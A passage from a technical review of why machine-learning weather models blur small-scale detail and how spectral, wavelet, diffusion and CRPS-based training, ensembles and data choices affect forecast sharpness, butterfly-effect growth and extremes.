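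*Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss* (Yan, Foo and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for forecasting radar images of rain over the next few hours. Its amplitude loss compares the strength of each Fourier wave in the forecast and real images. This loss ignores position, so shifting the whole image sideways, with its edges wrapped round, doesn't change it. The correlation loss compares how the waves are arranged but ignores overall brightness.

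Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose weights for a sum of the two losses, so each training step uses only one, chosen at random. The network first trains only on the correlation loss, to learn where the rain should be. Training then uses the amplitude loss more and more often.

This amplitude loss can still leave a little blur. Its best forecast for each wave has the average of the possible amplitudes. Power is amplitude squared, and the square of an average is lower than the average of the squares, so the forecast has too little power. If a wave is completely unpredictable and its coefficient follows a normal distribution, the best forecast has 79% of the true power. The AMSE largely avoids this at fine scales because it sums the power of many waves at each wavenumber, and that total varies much less than the power of any one wave.

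Yan and colleagues compared the new loss with squared error on radar data from the United States, France and Hong Kong, using three network designs per dataset. One of their scores, the critical success index, is the number of correct rain forecasts divided by the total number of correct rain forecasts, misses and false alarms. When they pooled the images into 16-pixel blocks, which tolerates small position errors, the new loss improved this score in all nine comparisons. For one network on the US data, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

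Yan and colleagues write that the new loss always improved such scores, but their own results show that, without pooling, the index fell in four of the nine comparisons, including all three on the French data. The mean absolute error rose in eight of the nine, by 2% to 12%. The new loss therefore produced more realistic rain near the right place, but often reduced accuracy at individual points. It also doesn't measure whether successive images fit together, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

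The waves in these losses extend across the whole map. A wavelet is a short packet of waves, so it describes detail of a particular size and orientation in one place. *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) used wavelets to train a regional version of FastNet. This version forecasts UK weather on a 1.5 km grid, together with global weather at a coarser resolution.

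The wavelet loss splits each map into bands by scale and orientation, with six orientations at each scale. It applies the amplitude and coherence terms of the AMSE to each band and ordinary squared error to the smooth remainder. In a test on an artificially blurred temperature map, the wavelet loss concentrated its corrections around features that had lost detail, such as those over the Scottish Highlands, while a version of the AMSE based on ordinary waves spread its corrections over much of the map. However, the wavelet loss still sums power over the whole region within each band, so an overly strong feature in one place can still compensate for a missing one elsewhere.

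Chappell and colleagues compared forecasts for 2023 from networks trained with squared error, the wave-based AMSE and the wavelet loss. One day ahead, the squared-error forecasts of wind and rain had far too little power at short wavelengths. AMSE restored some of the missing power, and the wavelet loss came closest to the real spectra. The wavelet loss also suppressed most of the excess power at the scale of the internal mesh, which AMSE had not removed in the earlier FastNet tests.

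At individual weather stations, the network trained on squared error generally had a slightly lower RMSE than the wavelet version, especially for rain. The wavelet version generally had a better CRPS when Chappell and colleagues treated the grid points around each station as a small ensemble, most clearly for wind. This score tolerates small position errors, but it can also improve because the forecast values near a station have a more realistic range.

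The comparison between the wavelet and wave-based losses is uneven. Chappell and colleagues used the wavelet loss throughout training, for both the global and the regional forecasts. They used the wave-based loss only for the regional forecasts in the last 28,200 of about 178,000 updates, and otherwise trained that network with squared error. The wavelet version's better spectra could therefore come partly from longer training on a loss that preserves detail. All three networks forecast too little of the heaviest rain, even one day ahead.

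## How probabilistic models avoid the blur, and where it comes back

A probabilistic weather model gives a different forecast each time it runs from the same starting state. Ideally, each run is a random draw from the predictive distribution, so it looks like weather that could happen. The average of many runs is still close to the conditional mean, so it is blurred. Most such models are either diffusion models, which turn random noise into a map in small steps, or models trained to minimise the CRPS, a score for forecast distributions.

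### Sharp members, blurred mean

An ensemble mean is smooth because averaging removes details the members disagree on, such as the exact position of a cold front. A single member has about twice the squared error of the mean, but it can keep the front sharp.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows the contrast on maps of humidity around Typhoon Hagibis, hours before it reached Japan in October 2019. GenCast is a diffusion model from Google DeepMind that forecasts in 12-hour steps on a quarter-degree grid. Its individual forecasts were sharp both 1 and 15 days ahead, and their power spectra closely matched ERA5's. The mean of 50 forecasts was somewhat blurred at 1 day and much more blurred at 15. GraphCast's single forecast resembled that mean at both lead times.

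Users of an ensemble can avoid some effects of blurring by measuring a feature in each member before averaging. In the earlier example of a round rainstorm with an uncertain position, the mean map had a peak of 20 mm. Every member would have a peak of 40 mm, so the average of the members' peaks is also 40 mm. Similarly, Price and colleagues found almost no bias in wind speeds calculated from each GenCast member, whereas GraphCast's speeds were much too low.

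Random draws also solve the problem of feeding a mean back into a nonlinear rule. In the earlier coin-toss example, a rollout of means gave −1 after two steps, but the true mean was −0.75. A probabilistic model would draw −0.5 or −1.5 at the first step and apply the rule to that number. Over many runs, the second step would average −0.75. If the one-step distribution is right, repeated draws give the right distribution at every lead time. GenCast therefore did not need to be trained on rollouts to produce sharp 15-day forecasts.

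### From averages to a sharp sample

GenCast's training loss is a squared error. For each training example, the developers take a map of the real change in the weather over 12 hours and add random noise of a known strength. A network called a denoiser is trained to predict the clean map from the noisy map and the two preceding weather states. By the earlier proof, its ideal output is the conditional mean of the clean map given these inputs.

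A single number shows what this implies. Let the clean value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and add noise with standard deviation *s*. If the noisy value is *x*, the ideal denoiser is

$$D(x,s)=\frac{x}{1+s^2}$$

At a noise level of *s* = 0.1, the denoiser removes about 1% of the value, and at *s* = 1 it halves it. GenCast starts from *s* = 80, where the formula divides by 6,401 and turns a noisy value of 80 into 0.012. Denoising pure noise in one step therefore gives almost exactly the mean, zero, every time. In the weather model, the equivalent of this mean is the conditional mean given the preceding weather, which is the blurred map that ordinary squared-error training would produce.

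A diffusion model avoids this result by moving only part of the way towards the denoiser's estimate. In the simplest version, lowering the noise from *s* to *t* changes the value to

$$x_{\text{new}}=D(x,s)+\frac{t}{s}\,\big(x-D(x,s)\big)$$

This keeps a fraction *t*/*s* of the gap between the noisy value and the estimate. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the less noisy value, and the procedure repeats until no noise remains. For the normal distribution, each step multiplies *x* by (1 + *st*)/(1 + *s*²). The table gives the spread of the final values, which should be 1, when the starting noise has a standard deviation of 80.

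| Noise levels | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|
| 80, 0 | 0.01 |
| 80, 1, 0 | 0.51 |
| GenCast's 20 levels, then 0 | 0.89 |
| Infinitely many | 1.00 |

With too few steps, the samples vary too little, and some of the blur comes back. GenCast uses a more accurate rule than the one above. It takes 20 steps and runs the denoiser twice in every step except the last, so each 12 hours of forecast requires 39 runs. It also adds a little fresh noise during sampling.

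At the coastal station, the wind will be either 10 m/s, with probability 0.8, or 30 m/s, with probability 0.2, and the procedure settles on one of the two. Suppose the noisy value is 26 m/s. If the noise has a standard deviation of 80 m/s, this value gives almost no information about the true outcome, and the ideal denoiser returns 14.1 m/s, close to the overall mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 m/s, the same value makes the storm very likely, and the denoiser returns 29.4 m/s. The procedure uses these averages to guide each run, not as the final forecast, and as the noise falls, the run ends at either 10 or 30 m/s.

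### A loss for whole distributions

Models trained on the CRPS take each forecast step in a single pass through the network, with random numbers as an extra input. Let *y* be the outcome, and let *X* and *X*′ be two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'|$$

The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. The second lowers the score when the draws differ from each other, so making the draws identical doesn't improve the score unless the outcome is certain.

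At the coastal station, a forecast that gives the storm a probability of *q* has an expected CRPS of

$$20\,\big[0.16+(q-0.2)^2\big]$$

The expected score is lowest, at 3.2 m/s, when the forecast gives the storm its true probability of 0.2. It rises to 4.0 m/s if the forecast probability is 0 and to 5.0 m/s if it is 0.5.

The CRPS also combines the quantile losses at every level. If $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the forecast distribution and $L_\alpha$ is the quantile loss, then

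$$\mathrm{CRPS}=2\int_0^1 L_\alpha(q_\alpha,y)\,d\alpha$$

Each quantile loss has its lowest expected value at the true quantile, so the CRPS has its lowest expected value when the whole distribution is right. A single forecast *x* has the same value at every quantile, so the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, |*x* − *y*|. A deterministic model trained on the CRPS would therefore learn to predict the median, which is also blurred.

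The minus sign in the first formula is essential, because with a plus sign the best ensemble would consist of identical members at the median. Subich and colleagues misprint it as a plus in an appendix, but their results fit the correct formula. The version of GraphCast with more varied forecasts had a better CRPS even though the error of the ensemble mean hardly changed.

During training, a network produces only a few members for each starting state, which can also bring the blur back. The usual formula for *M* members averages the distances over all *M*² pairs, including each member paired with itself at a distance of zero, so it understates the spread. With two members, it halves the second term on average. At the coastal station, the best-scoring two-member forecast would then never include the storm, and the best-scoring four-member forecast would give it a probability of 0.1, half the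 true value.

The "fair" CRPS corrects this by leaving out the self-pairs:

$$\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, point out a weakness in the fair score. If every member but one equals the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. The low-precision arithmetic common in training makes such exact matches more likely. They therefore combine 95% of the fair score with 5% of the usual one. With two members, the best-scoring storm probability under that mixture would be 0.19, close to the true 0.2.

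### Right for each town, wrong for the map

The CRPS applies to one quantity at a time, and in weather modelling it is usually averaged over all variables and grid points. This average is best when the distribution at each point is right, even if the forecast gets the relationships between points wrong.

In the example of the storm that will drop 10 mm of rain on exactly one of three towns, a correct model picks one town at random and puts the rain there. A second model decides separately for each town, with a one-in-three chance of 10 mm. Both models give the correct distribution for each town, so both have an expected CRPS of 2.2 mm per town. But on average, only 12 of every 27 maps from the second model show rain in exactly one town. The other 15 show outcomes that cannot happen, since 8 have no rain, 6 have rain in two towns and 1 has rain in all three.

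The two models score differently on total rainfall. The total is certain to be 10 mm, so the correct model has a CRPS of zero. The second model's total varies between 0 and 30 mm, and its CRPS is 1.6 mm.

In real weather, neighbouring grid points usually have similar values. A model that drew each point's value independently would produce grainy maps with far too much power at small scales, which is the opposite of blurring. Averaging the CRPS over points therefore removes the incentive to blur but doesn't ensure a realistic map, so developers have to get the spatial patterns right by other means.

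### Shared noise and spectral terms

One approach is to use the same few random numbers across the whole map. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model that does this and is trained on the fair CRPS with two members. Each six-hour step uses 32 random numbers to adjust the network's internal calculations in the same way at every location. These numbers are the only source of randomness for about 87 million output values, so the model has no separate noise for each location.

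Shared noise can still produce the wrong relationships between places. In the three-town example, a single random number could correctly choose one town to get rain. It could also bring rain to all three towns one time in three and leave them all dry otherwise. Each town has the right distribution under both rules, so both get the same loss. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not guarantee the correct relationships. They suggest that, with so little noise available, learning them is the easiest way for the network to score well everywhere.

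Their tests support this explanation. They averaged forecasts over areas between 120 and 3,828 km across and computed the CRPS of the averages, much like scoring the total rain over the three towns. FGN scored 8.7% better than GenCast on average, even though GenCast's training covers the whole map jointly. Part of this lead comes from better local forecasts, since FGN's CRPS at individual points was also 6.5% better. But a model with badly wrong spatial patterns probably wouldn't do so well on area averages.

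ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise at every point of the network's internal grid, and the network's later layers combine it across neighbouring points. At first, its forecasts of 500 hPa height gained false small-scale variability, which spread to larger scales with lead time, and by 300 hours the contour lines were wiggly. AIFS-CRPS calculates each new state by adding a predicted change to the previous state, so small errors in the fine detail could carry over from step to step. Lang and colleagues reduced the problem by smoothing the previous state to a grid of about 310 km before adding the change, so the network has to create the fine detail afresh at each step. A slight excess of small-scale variability remained, but it no longer grew noticeably.

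A third approach, used in *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), changes the loss by adding a second CRPS term that scores the waves making up the map. Separate noise at each grid point would give these waves the wrong distribution, so the second term penalises it, just as scoring the total penalises independent rain in the three towns. The model also receives random fields with several length and time scales. But because the added term scores each wave's coefficient separately, some relationships between waves could still be wrong, such as the alignment of crests that forms a narrow shower.

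In *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026) compared several models' forecasts of surface wind speed one day ahead, from 720 starting times in 2020. The probabilistic models had spectral power close to ERA5's, while GraphCast, Aurora and Pangu-Weather had too little at fine scales. The comparison used a 1.5° grid, which can't show waves shorter than about 330 km. Zhdanov and colleagues attribute a bump in GenCast's spectrum near that limit to the coarser mesh inside its network.

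The table summarises what the models' developers and Zhdanov and colleagues report about small-scale power.

| Model | Source of randomness | Small-scale power |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast | A map of noise, refined in 20 steps | Close to ERA5 at 1 and 15 days, with a bump near the finest scale at 1 day |
| FGN | 32 numbers shared by the whole map | No blurring up to 15 days, but some excess, notably near 100 km in smooth fields |
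| AIFS-CRPS | Separate noise at each point of an internal grid | No loss as lead time grows, and a slight excess in 500 hPa height |
| FourCastNet 3 | Random fields with several length and time scales | Realistic up to 60 days |

These results agree with the ten-model comparison, in which models with probabilistic losses kept their small-scale power. Their remaining faults mostly involve too much fine detail. Forecasts can also have visible flaws that hardly affect the spectrum, such as the faint honeycomb patterns in FGN's 15-day humidity maps, which match its internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which could force false links between neighbouring points.

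### Why ensembles of averages spread too little

A forecaster can make an ensemble with less computation from models trained on squared error, by altering the starting state, using several separately trained networks, or combining forecasts that started at different times. Such ensembles usually have too little spread, meaning that the members' standard deviation is smaller than the RMSE of their mean. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the two are approximately equal.

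The variance identity explains the shortfall. Let *A* be the available observations and *Z* the true starting state, which *A* only partly determines. If the observations add nothing once the state is known, the uncertainty about the outcome *Y* is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y|A)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y|Z]\,\big|\,A\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y|Z)\,\big|\,A\big]$$

An ideal squared-error model returns E[*Y*|*Z*] for each starting state it receives. Running it from a realistic set of starting states therefore reproduces only the variance that comes from uncertainty about the starting state. The model averages out the variance that remains for a given starting state. If uncertainty about the starting state accounts for 36% of the total variance, the ensemble's spread is only 0.6 times the error of its mean. Larger changes to the starting states could increase the spread, but they would no longer represent the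 real uncertainty in those states.

Price and colleagues tested this approach with GraphCast. They altered its starting states using differences from ERA5's small ensemble, then added smooth random changes because the differences alone produced too little spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident. Its CRPS was better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for only 27% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, while GenCast's was significantly better for 97.4%. The learned model may also respond too weakly to small changes. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* notes that in some models trained on reanalyses, small initial differences fail to grow as they would in the real atmosphere.

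An ensemble of several networks has a similar limitation. They are all trained to predict the conditional mean, so with ideal training their forecasts would be identical. In practice, their forecasts differ because of each network's errors in estimating that mean, and these differences need not match the uncertainty of the weather. Lang and colleagues report that such ensembles tend to have too little spread.

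Combining separately trained networks with altered starting states can work better than either method alone. According to Subich and colleagues, a large ensemble by Mahesh and colleagues did this with 29 networks and was well calibrated, although each member was too smooth. Large weather systems supply most of the variance, so an ensemble can have the right total spread even if its members lack fine detail.

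Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) compared models using ensembles of forecasts with different starting times, and Subich and colleagues used the same method to test GraphCast. Subich and colleagues describe a loss of ensemble variability as a common effect of training on rollouts, citing the Brenowitz comparison as an example. The variance identity may explain this loss, because rollout training moves the target towards the mean at longer lead times, when the outcome depends less on small details of the starting state. Forecasts from different starting states therefore become more alike, and the first term of the identity shrinks.

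Subich and colleagues did not find the same collapse with their adjusted loss. The version trained only on single steps had more spread at first than the rollout-trained version, but their ratios of spread to error converged at longer lead times for most variables. The ratio is harder to interpret for these ensembles because members with later starting times are generally more accurate.

### Adding a random residual to the mean

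Some models supply the missing variance with a second network, which is generative. The first network predicts the conditional mean, and the second draws a random residual, the difference between a possible outcome and that mean. Adding the two gives one possible outcome. ArchesWeatherGen, a global forecasting model by Couairon and colleagues (2024), works this way, as does CorrDiff, a diffusion model from NVIDIA that adds fine detail to coarse weather maps.

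At the coastal station, the first network would predict 14 m/s. The second, generative network would draw a residual of −4 m/s with probability 0.8 or +16 m/s with probability 0.2, so the sum is 10 or 30 m/s. The residual averages zero, so the mean of many forecasts is still 14 m/s. Squared error does no harm in the first stage, because the mean is not the final map. The first stage also leaves the second network with less to learn. If the conditional mean has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, the residual contains 64% of the variance. GenCast also generates a difference, but measures it from the present weather, so its random process has to produce the predictable changes as well.

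The residual has to depend on the input. In the earlier season, the wind is certain to be 10 m/s on half the days, and the other half are like the day at the coastal station. If the second network drew residuals from the whole season regardless of the input, it would forecast 26 m/s on a tenth of the certain days and 6 m/s on four-tenths of them. The overall variance would be right, but the network would forecast storms on some days with no risk of them.

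The second network can also learn residuals that are too small. If the first network has partly memorised its training data, it makes smaller errors on those data than on new weather. If the second network learns from these smaller errors, its forecasts will vary too little, and part of the blur will come back. Developers can reduce the problem by calculating residuals for years the first network has not seen.

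In the one-day comparison by Zhdanov and colleagues, ArchesWeatherGen's wind speeds had nearly realistic power at fine scales, while those of ArchesWeather, a related deterministic model, had too little. This fits the theory, although the models differ in more than the added residual.

### Storm intensity in Google DeepMind's cyclone model

A probabilistic loss can't supply detail that is missing from the training data, and tropical cyclones in ERA5 are too weak. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) reports that global learned models were still worse than physics-based models at forecasting a cyclone's strongest wind, partly because ERA5 doesn't capture the structure of real storms. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* examines forecasts of Typhoon Saola (2023) in which the probabilistic GenCast and the deterministic Pangu-Weather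 both had difficulty with intensity, although their tracks were broadly realistic for the first few days. A small additional model that used the forecast maps as input recovered much of the missing skill.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones. The model predicts each storm's position, strongest wind and size along with the weather maps, so forecasters don't have to read the intensity off a map. It uses the FGN design and learns from both global weather data and a record of nearly 5,000 observed storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

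The model's average error in forecasting the strongest wind three days ahead is about 11 knots, or 5.7 m/s, lower than that of HWRF, a physics-based hurricane model. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, covers storms from 2023 to 2025. On average, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts with lead times at least a day shorter.

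The developers added the storm records as well as using a probabilistic loss, so the model's success doesn't show that the loss alone corrected the weak storms. It also doesn't show that the winds on the forecast maps are strong enough. The model works with data on a 28 km grid, and a smaller version with a 111 km grid also performs well. The inner core of a cyclone is too small for the coarser grid, so the network presumably infers much of the intensity from the surrounding weather and the storm's history. Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why the model is accurate at such coarse resolution.

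In operational use, the model's lead is clearer for track than for intensity. TechFeed (2026) reports that, in a simulated test, adding the model to the weighted multi-model averages used by the US National Hurricane Center improved track forecasts by 28% and intensity forecasts by about 6%. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy nevertheless ranks it among the best models for both track and intensity by the end of the 2025 Atlantic season.

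An average can still hide the most dangerous outcome, even when every member has a realistic intensity. If 10 of 1,000 members forecast a peak wind of 70 m/s and the rest forecast 40 m/s, their mean is 40.3 m/s. The ensemble has to be large enough to include rare cases, and its users have to look at individual members. In 2026 Google DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 to 1,000 members, partly to capture rapid strengthening like that of Hurricane Melissa in 2025. An ensemble of 50 independent members has about a 60% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 1%. With 1,000 members, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

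## Other causes of smoothing, and how to tell them apart

An ideal forecast under squared error lacks only the detail that its input cannot determine. Real networks can lose predictable detail too. They may learn fine patterns slowly, process the weather on a coarse internal grid, or learn from data that are already too smooth. Any of these can reduce the forecast's spectral power at small scales, so a smooth map alone doesn't show that a model has learned the conditional mean.

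### Slow learning of fine patterns

Neural networks tend to learn large-scale patterns sooner and better than fine ones, which is known as spectral bias. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes blurring partly to this bias, citing a 2023 paper by Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh.

Training changes a network in many small steps. In a simplified mathematical picture, the network's error consists of separate patterns, and each one shrinks at its own rate *r*. After a training time *t*, the share of a pattern's error that remains is

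$$e^{-rt}$$

Training usually reduces error faster in broad patterns than in fine ones. Suppose both errors decay exponentially, with the fine pattern's rate a hundredth of the broad pattern's. When training has removed 99% of the error in the broad pattern, it has removed only 4.5% of the error in the fine one. If the network started with neither pattern, its forecasts now contain the fine pattern at 4.5% of its real strength. Fine patterns also contribute little to the total loss, so developers who watch only the total may stop training too soon.

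In this example, the fine pattern is fully predictable, and the network reproduces its shape but makes it much too weak. The coherence is 1 and the amplitude ratio is 0.045. Squared error is lowest when the two are equal, so an amplitude ratio far below the coherence is a sign of unfinished learning.

Subich and colleagues found no such gap for the 400 km temperature waves they tracked during GraphCast's training. But spectral bias can also lower the coherence itself. If a network has learned to predict fine waves badly, weak ones give a lower squared error. The amplitude ratio and coherence would then match even though the network's forecasts were smoother than the true conditional mean.

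### Coarse grids inside the network

To save computation, many weather networks first convert the map to a coarser internal grid, with more numbers at each point. Fine detail can disappear at this stage, and false detail can appear through aliasing.

A grid of eight points around a circle can represent waves that fit around the circle up to four times. If a network squares a wave that fits three times, the result contains a wave that fits six times, which is too fine for the grid. At the eight points, this wave has the same values as a wave that fits twice, so later calculations can't tell them apart. Zhdanov and colleagues explain that when a network converts its results back to the full grid, the misplaced energy can reappear as false fine detail.

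Mosaic is a probabilistic model with a 1.5° grid, designed to avoid this problem. Its first layers work on a mesh of 49,152 points, more than the 29,040 in the weather data. Two other versions were built to test the design. One starts on a mesh of 12,288 points, and the other predicts the change in the weather instead of the next state. The table gives the power in one-day forecasts of surface wind speed, relative to ERA5, at the finest scale the grid can show.

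| Model | Type | Power ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stormer | Deterministic | 0.24 |
| ArchesWeather-Mx4 | Deterministic | 0.47 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Probabilistic | 0.96 |
| Mosaic | Probabilistic | 0.97 |
| Mosaic, predicting changes | Probabilistic | 1.00 |
| Mosaic, coarser mesh | Probabilistic | 1.02 |

Zhdanov and colleagues attribute the two low ratios to deterministic training. The coarser mesh raised Mosaic's six-hour error by 3.9% in a smaller-scale test, but it didn't make the forecasts smoother. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee good detail either. The version that predicts changes has exactly the same power as ERA5 at this scale, but Zhdanov and colleagues attribute its extra power to small errors that carry over from one state to the next.

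Deterministic training doesn't fully explain the low ratios either. Stormer and ArchesWeather-Mx4 both forecast from ERA5 on grids of about 1.5°, so their conditional means one day ahead should be almost the same. If both models predicted those means exactly, they would have nearly equal power, but ArchesWeather-Mx4 has twice as much as Stormer. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because Zhdanov and colleagues list Stormer's error scores as those of an ensemble mean. If Stormer's spectrum also comes from averaged forecasts, it will show less power than the spectrum of a single forecast.

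Mosaic's coarse-mesh test applies only to a model trained on the CRPS. Under squared error, the same missing information could cause smoothing, because a network that can't place fine waves accurately lowers its error by weakening them. Zhdanov and colleagues trained a small version of Mosaic on squared error, changing only the loss function. Its six-hour error was 0.9% higher than that of the probabilistic version's ensemble mean. They don't report its spectrum, which would have shown directly how much the loss function contributes to the blur.

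Garg and colleagues argue that design matters less than data and loss. They cite a 2024 study by To and colleagues, who replaced Pangu-Weather's three-dimensional design with a simpler two-dimensional one and obtained a lower RMSE, but who also improved the training procedure.

Garg and colleagues also found that, for the height of the 500 hPa surface, their ten models shared about half of their error variance at day 1 and 60% at day 5. If all the models predicted the true conditional mean, their forecasts would be identical and they would share all of it. The unshared part must come from differences between the models, including the random detail in the probabilistic ones.

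### Data that are already smooth

A network that reproduces its training data perfectly can still make forecasts smoother than the real atmosphere if the data are too smooth. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), compared wind spectra from ECMWF's control forecast with those from ICON, the German physics-based model, on a 2.5 km grid. ICON had more energy at all scales below 400 km. ECMWF's model produces the data that most learned models train on, so those data probably have too little energy at these scales.

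Training data can also add detail that the starting state lacks. In *Emerging AI-based weather prediction models as downscaling tools* (2024), a learned model started from artificially smoothed weather maps. After a few steps, its forecasts were about as detailed as its training data. Forecast quality fell as the smoothing increased, but remained acceptable even when the starting maps were only as detailed as those from a model with about 300 km resolution. Some fine patterns follow from the terrain and the large-scale weather, which the smoothing left largely intact, so the model can restore them. It can't recover the actual position of a small storm that the smoothing erased.

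Smooth training data cannot explain why a forecast is smoother than those data. Most published spectra compare forecasts with ERA5 or with ECMWF's operational starting states, so a large deficit in those spectra usually has another cause. A deficit inherited from the data should stay roughly constant during a forecast, whereas the blur in GraphCast grows with lead time. Comparisons with observations are harder to interpret. A forecast cyclone can be weaker than the real one because ERA5's cyclones are too weak, because the model averages over possible positions, or for both reasons.

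### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can separate these causes by changing only the loss, changing only the network, or comparing a forecast with the mean of a large ensemble. Finished models rarely differ in just one respect. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* notes that step length, rollout training and filtering all interact with how forecast errors grow.

Subich and colleagues changed only the loss when they retrained GraphCast, and much of the missing fine-scale power returned. The network's coarse internal mesh therefore did not prevent it from producing strong fine waves. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the original blur an ideal network trained with squared error would also produce, because that depends on how predictable the fine waves are.

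This question can be answered by comparing the forecast with an ensemble mean, which approximates the conditional mean directly. If the forecast has less power than the ensemble mean, the network has lost predictable detail. Selz and colleagues have compared several learned models with ECMWF's ensemble. The GenCast humidity maps and the fluid simulation described earlier are smaller tests of this kind, and the results of both were consistent with averaging.

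The ensemble has to be large, because a mean of *M* members retains some of their random detail. If the ideal forecast has a coherence of *C* with the real weather, the ensemble mean's share of the real power is

$$C^2+\frac{1-C^2}{M}$$

With 50 members and a coherence of 0.7, the ensemble mean has 50% of the real power, close to the ideal 49%. At a coherence of 0.1, it has 3%, three times the ideal 1%, so a perfectly trained model would look too smooth compared with the ensemble mean.

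The ensemble must also have the right spread. If its members agree too closely on fine detail, their mean is too sharp, and even a perfectly trained model would look too smooth by comparison. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that for temperature over land, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble was only 65% to 70% of what its errors implied at short lead times, rising to about 88% after five days.

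### The missing butterfly effect

In physics-based models, very small disturbances grow rapidly in thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales, which sets the limit on predictability described earlier. Meteorologists often call this the butterfly effect. *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce it, but broadly agreed with physics-based models when the disturbances were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state.

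In 2026, Selz and Craig tested six learned models with very different designs. They started five forecasts per model from states that differed by 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In the 2.5 km version of ICON, the energy of the differences rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no rapid growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise. The growth had no clear connection to rainfall, and in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM it vanished when the models ran on CPUs instead of GPUs.

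Blurring alone doesn't explain the failure to reproduce the butterfly effect, because GenCast also failed to reproduce it even though its wind spectrum stayed realistic down to about 300 km. Selz and Craig suggest that the training data and the loss together cause the failure. The starting states in those data differ from the real atmosphere about 1,000 times as much as the test states differed from each other. Two almost identical inputs are therefore consistent with nearly the same set of futures, and an ideal deterministic model predicts nearly the same mean for both.

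Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the training data, but they argue that the problem is mainly missing scales and variables rather than averaging. They tested this with the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and a squared-error loss, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. The training data contained either all the variables or only the slow ones, at time steps of 1, 5 or 10 times the step used to solve the equations.

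Small errors grew rapidly in the forecasting network with all the variables and the shortest step, much like the butterfly effect. The network with only the slow variables and the longest step did not show this rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate, and small errors in them grew about an eighth as fast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned weather models are accurate partly because they learn the average effect of small-scale processes without having to forecast those processes.

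The experiment shows that squared error does not by itself remove the butterfly effect. It is weaker evidence against averaging as a cause, because coarse data and averaging are not separate explanations in this test. With all 264 variables, the present state determines the next one exactly, so the conditional mean is the true outcome. Without the fast variables, several outcomes are possible, and predicting their average minimises the expected squared error.

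Generative models provide better evidence, because they don't output an average. A diffusion model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, also lacked the butterfly effect. Because the PlaSim data came directly from a simulation, this result is also evidence that errors in the starting data aren't a necessary cause. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite FourCastNet's second version as another model with realistic fine scales but no butterfly effect. However, Selz and Craig found that it was the smoothest of the learned models they tested, with too little energy even at 2,000 km.

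Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran the four published Pangu-Weather networks, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Small disturbances grew faster as the step became shorter, and the 1-hour network came closest to ICON's behaviour. But its forecasts of the 500 hPa height were much worse. Their correlation with the real departures from normal stayed at or above 0.6 for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network.

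They do not claim that the 1-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect. Its fastest growth was not always near rain, and at the finest scales it produced variation that ERA5 barely contains. It could also become unstable near the poles, so they excluded latitudes above 60° when they measured the growth. The shorter step further complicates the comparison because errors can build up over 24 times as many steps, and each step has less uncertainty to average out. Pangu-Weather was trained on absolute error rather than squared error, but the same problem applies.

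Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are much larger than the disturbances in their tests. They estimate that rapid small-scale error growth would dominate only if starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size. The missing effect matters more to researchers who want to use learned models to study how far ahead weather is predictable.

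### Record-breaking weather

Averaging weakens forecasts of extreme weather, but a network may also underestimate a record because its training data contain few or no comparable events. A shortfall on record days is consistent with both explanations.

Garg and colleagues state that all data-driven models underestimate record-breaking extremes, by an amount that grows in proportion to how far the event exceeds the old record. They report such a pattern in heatwaves and cold spells from 2021 to 2023. However, a perfect conditional mean would show a similar pattern even with unlimited training data. In the earlier single-variable example, the ideal forecast had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. On days when the outcome is *y* standard deviations above average, the ideal forecast averages

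$$0.6^2\,y=0.36\,y$$

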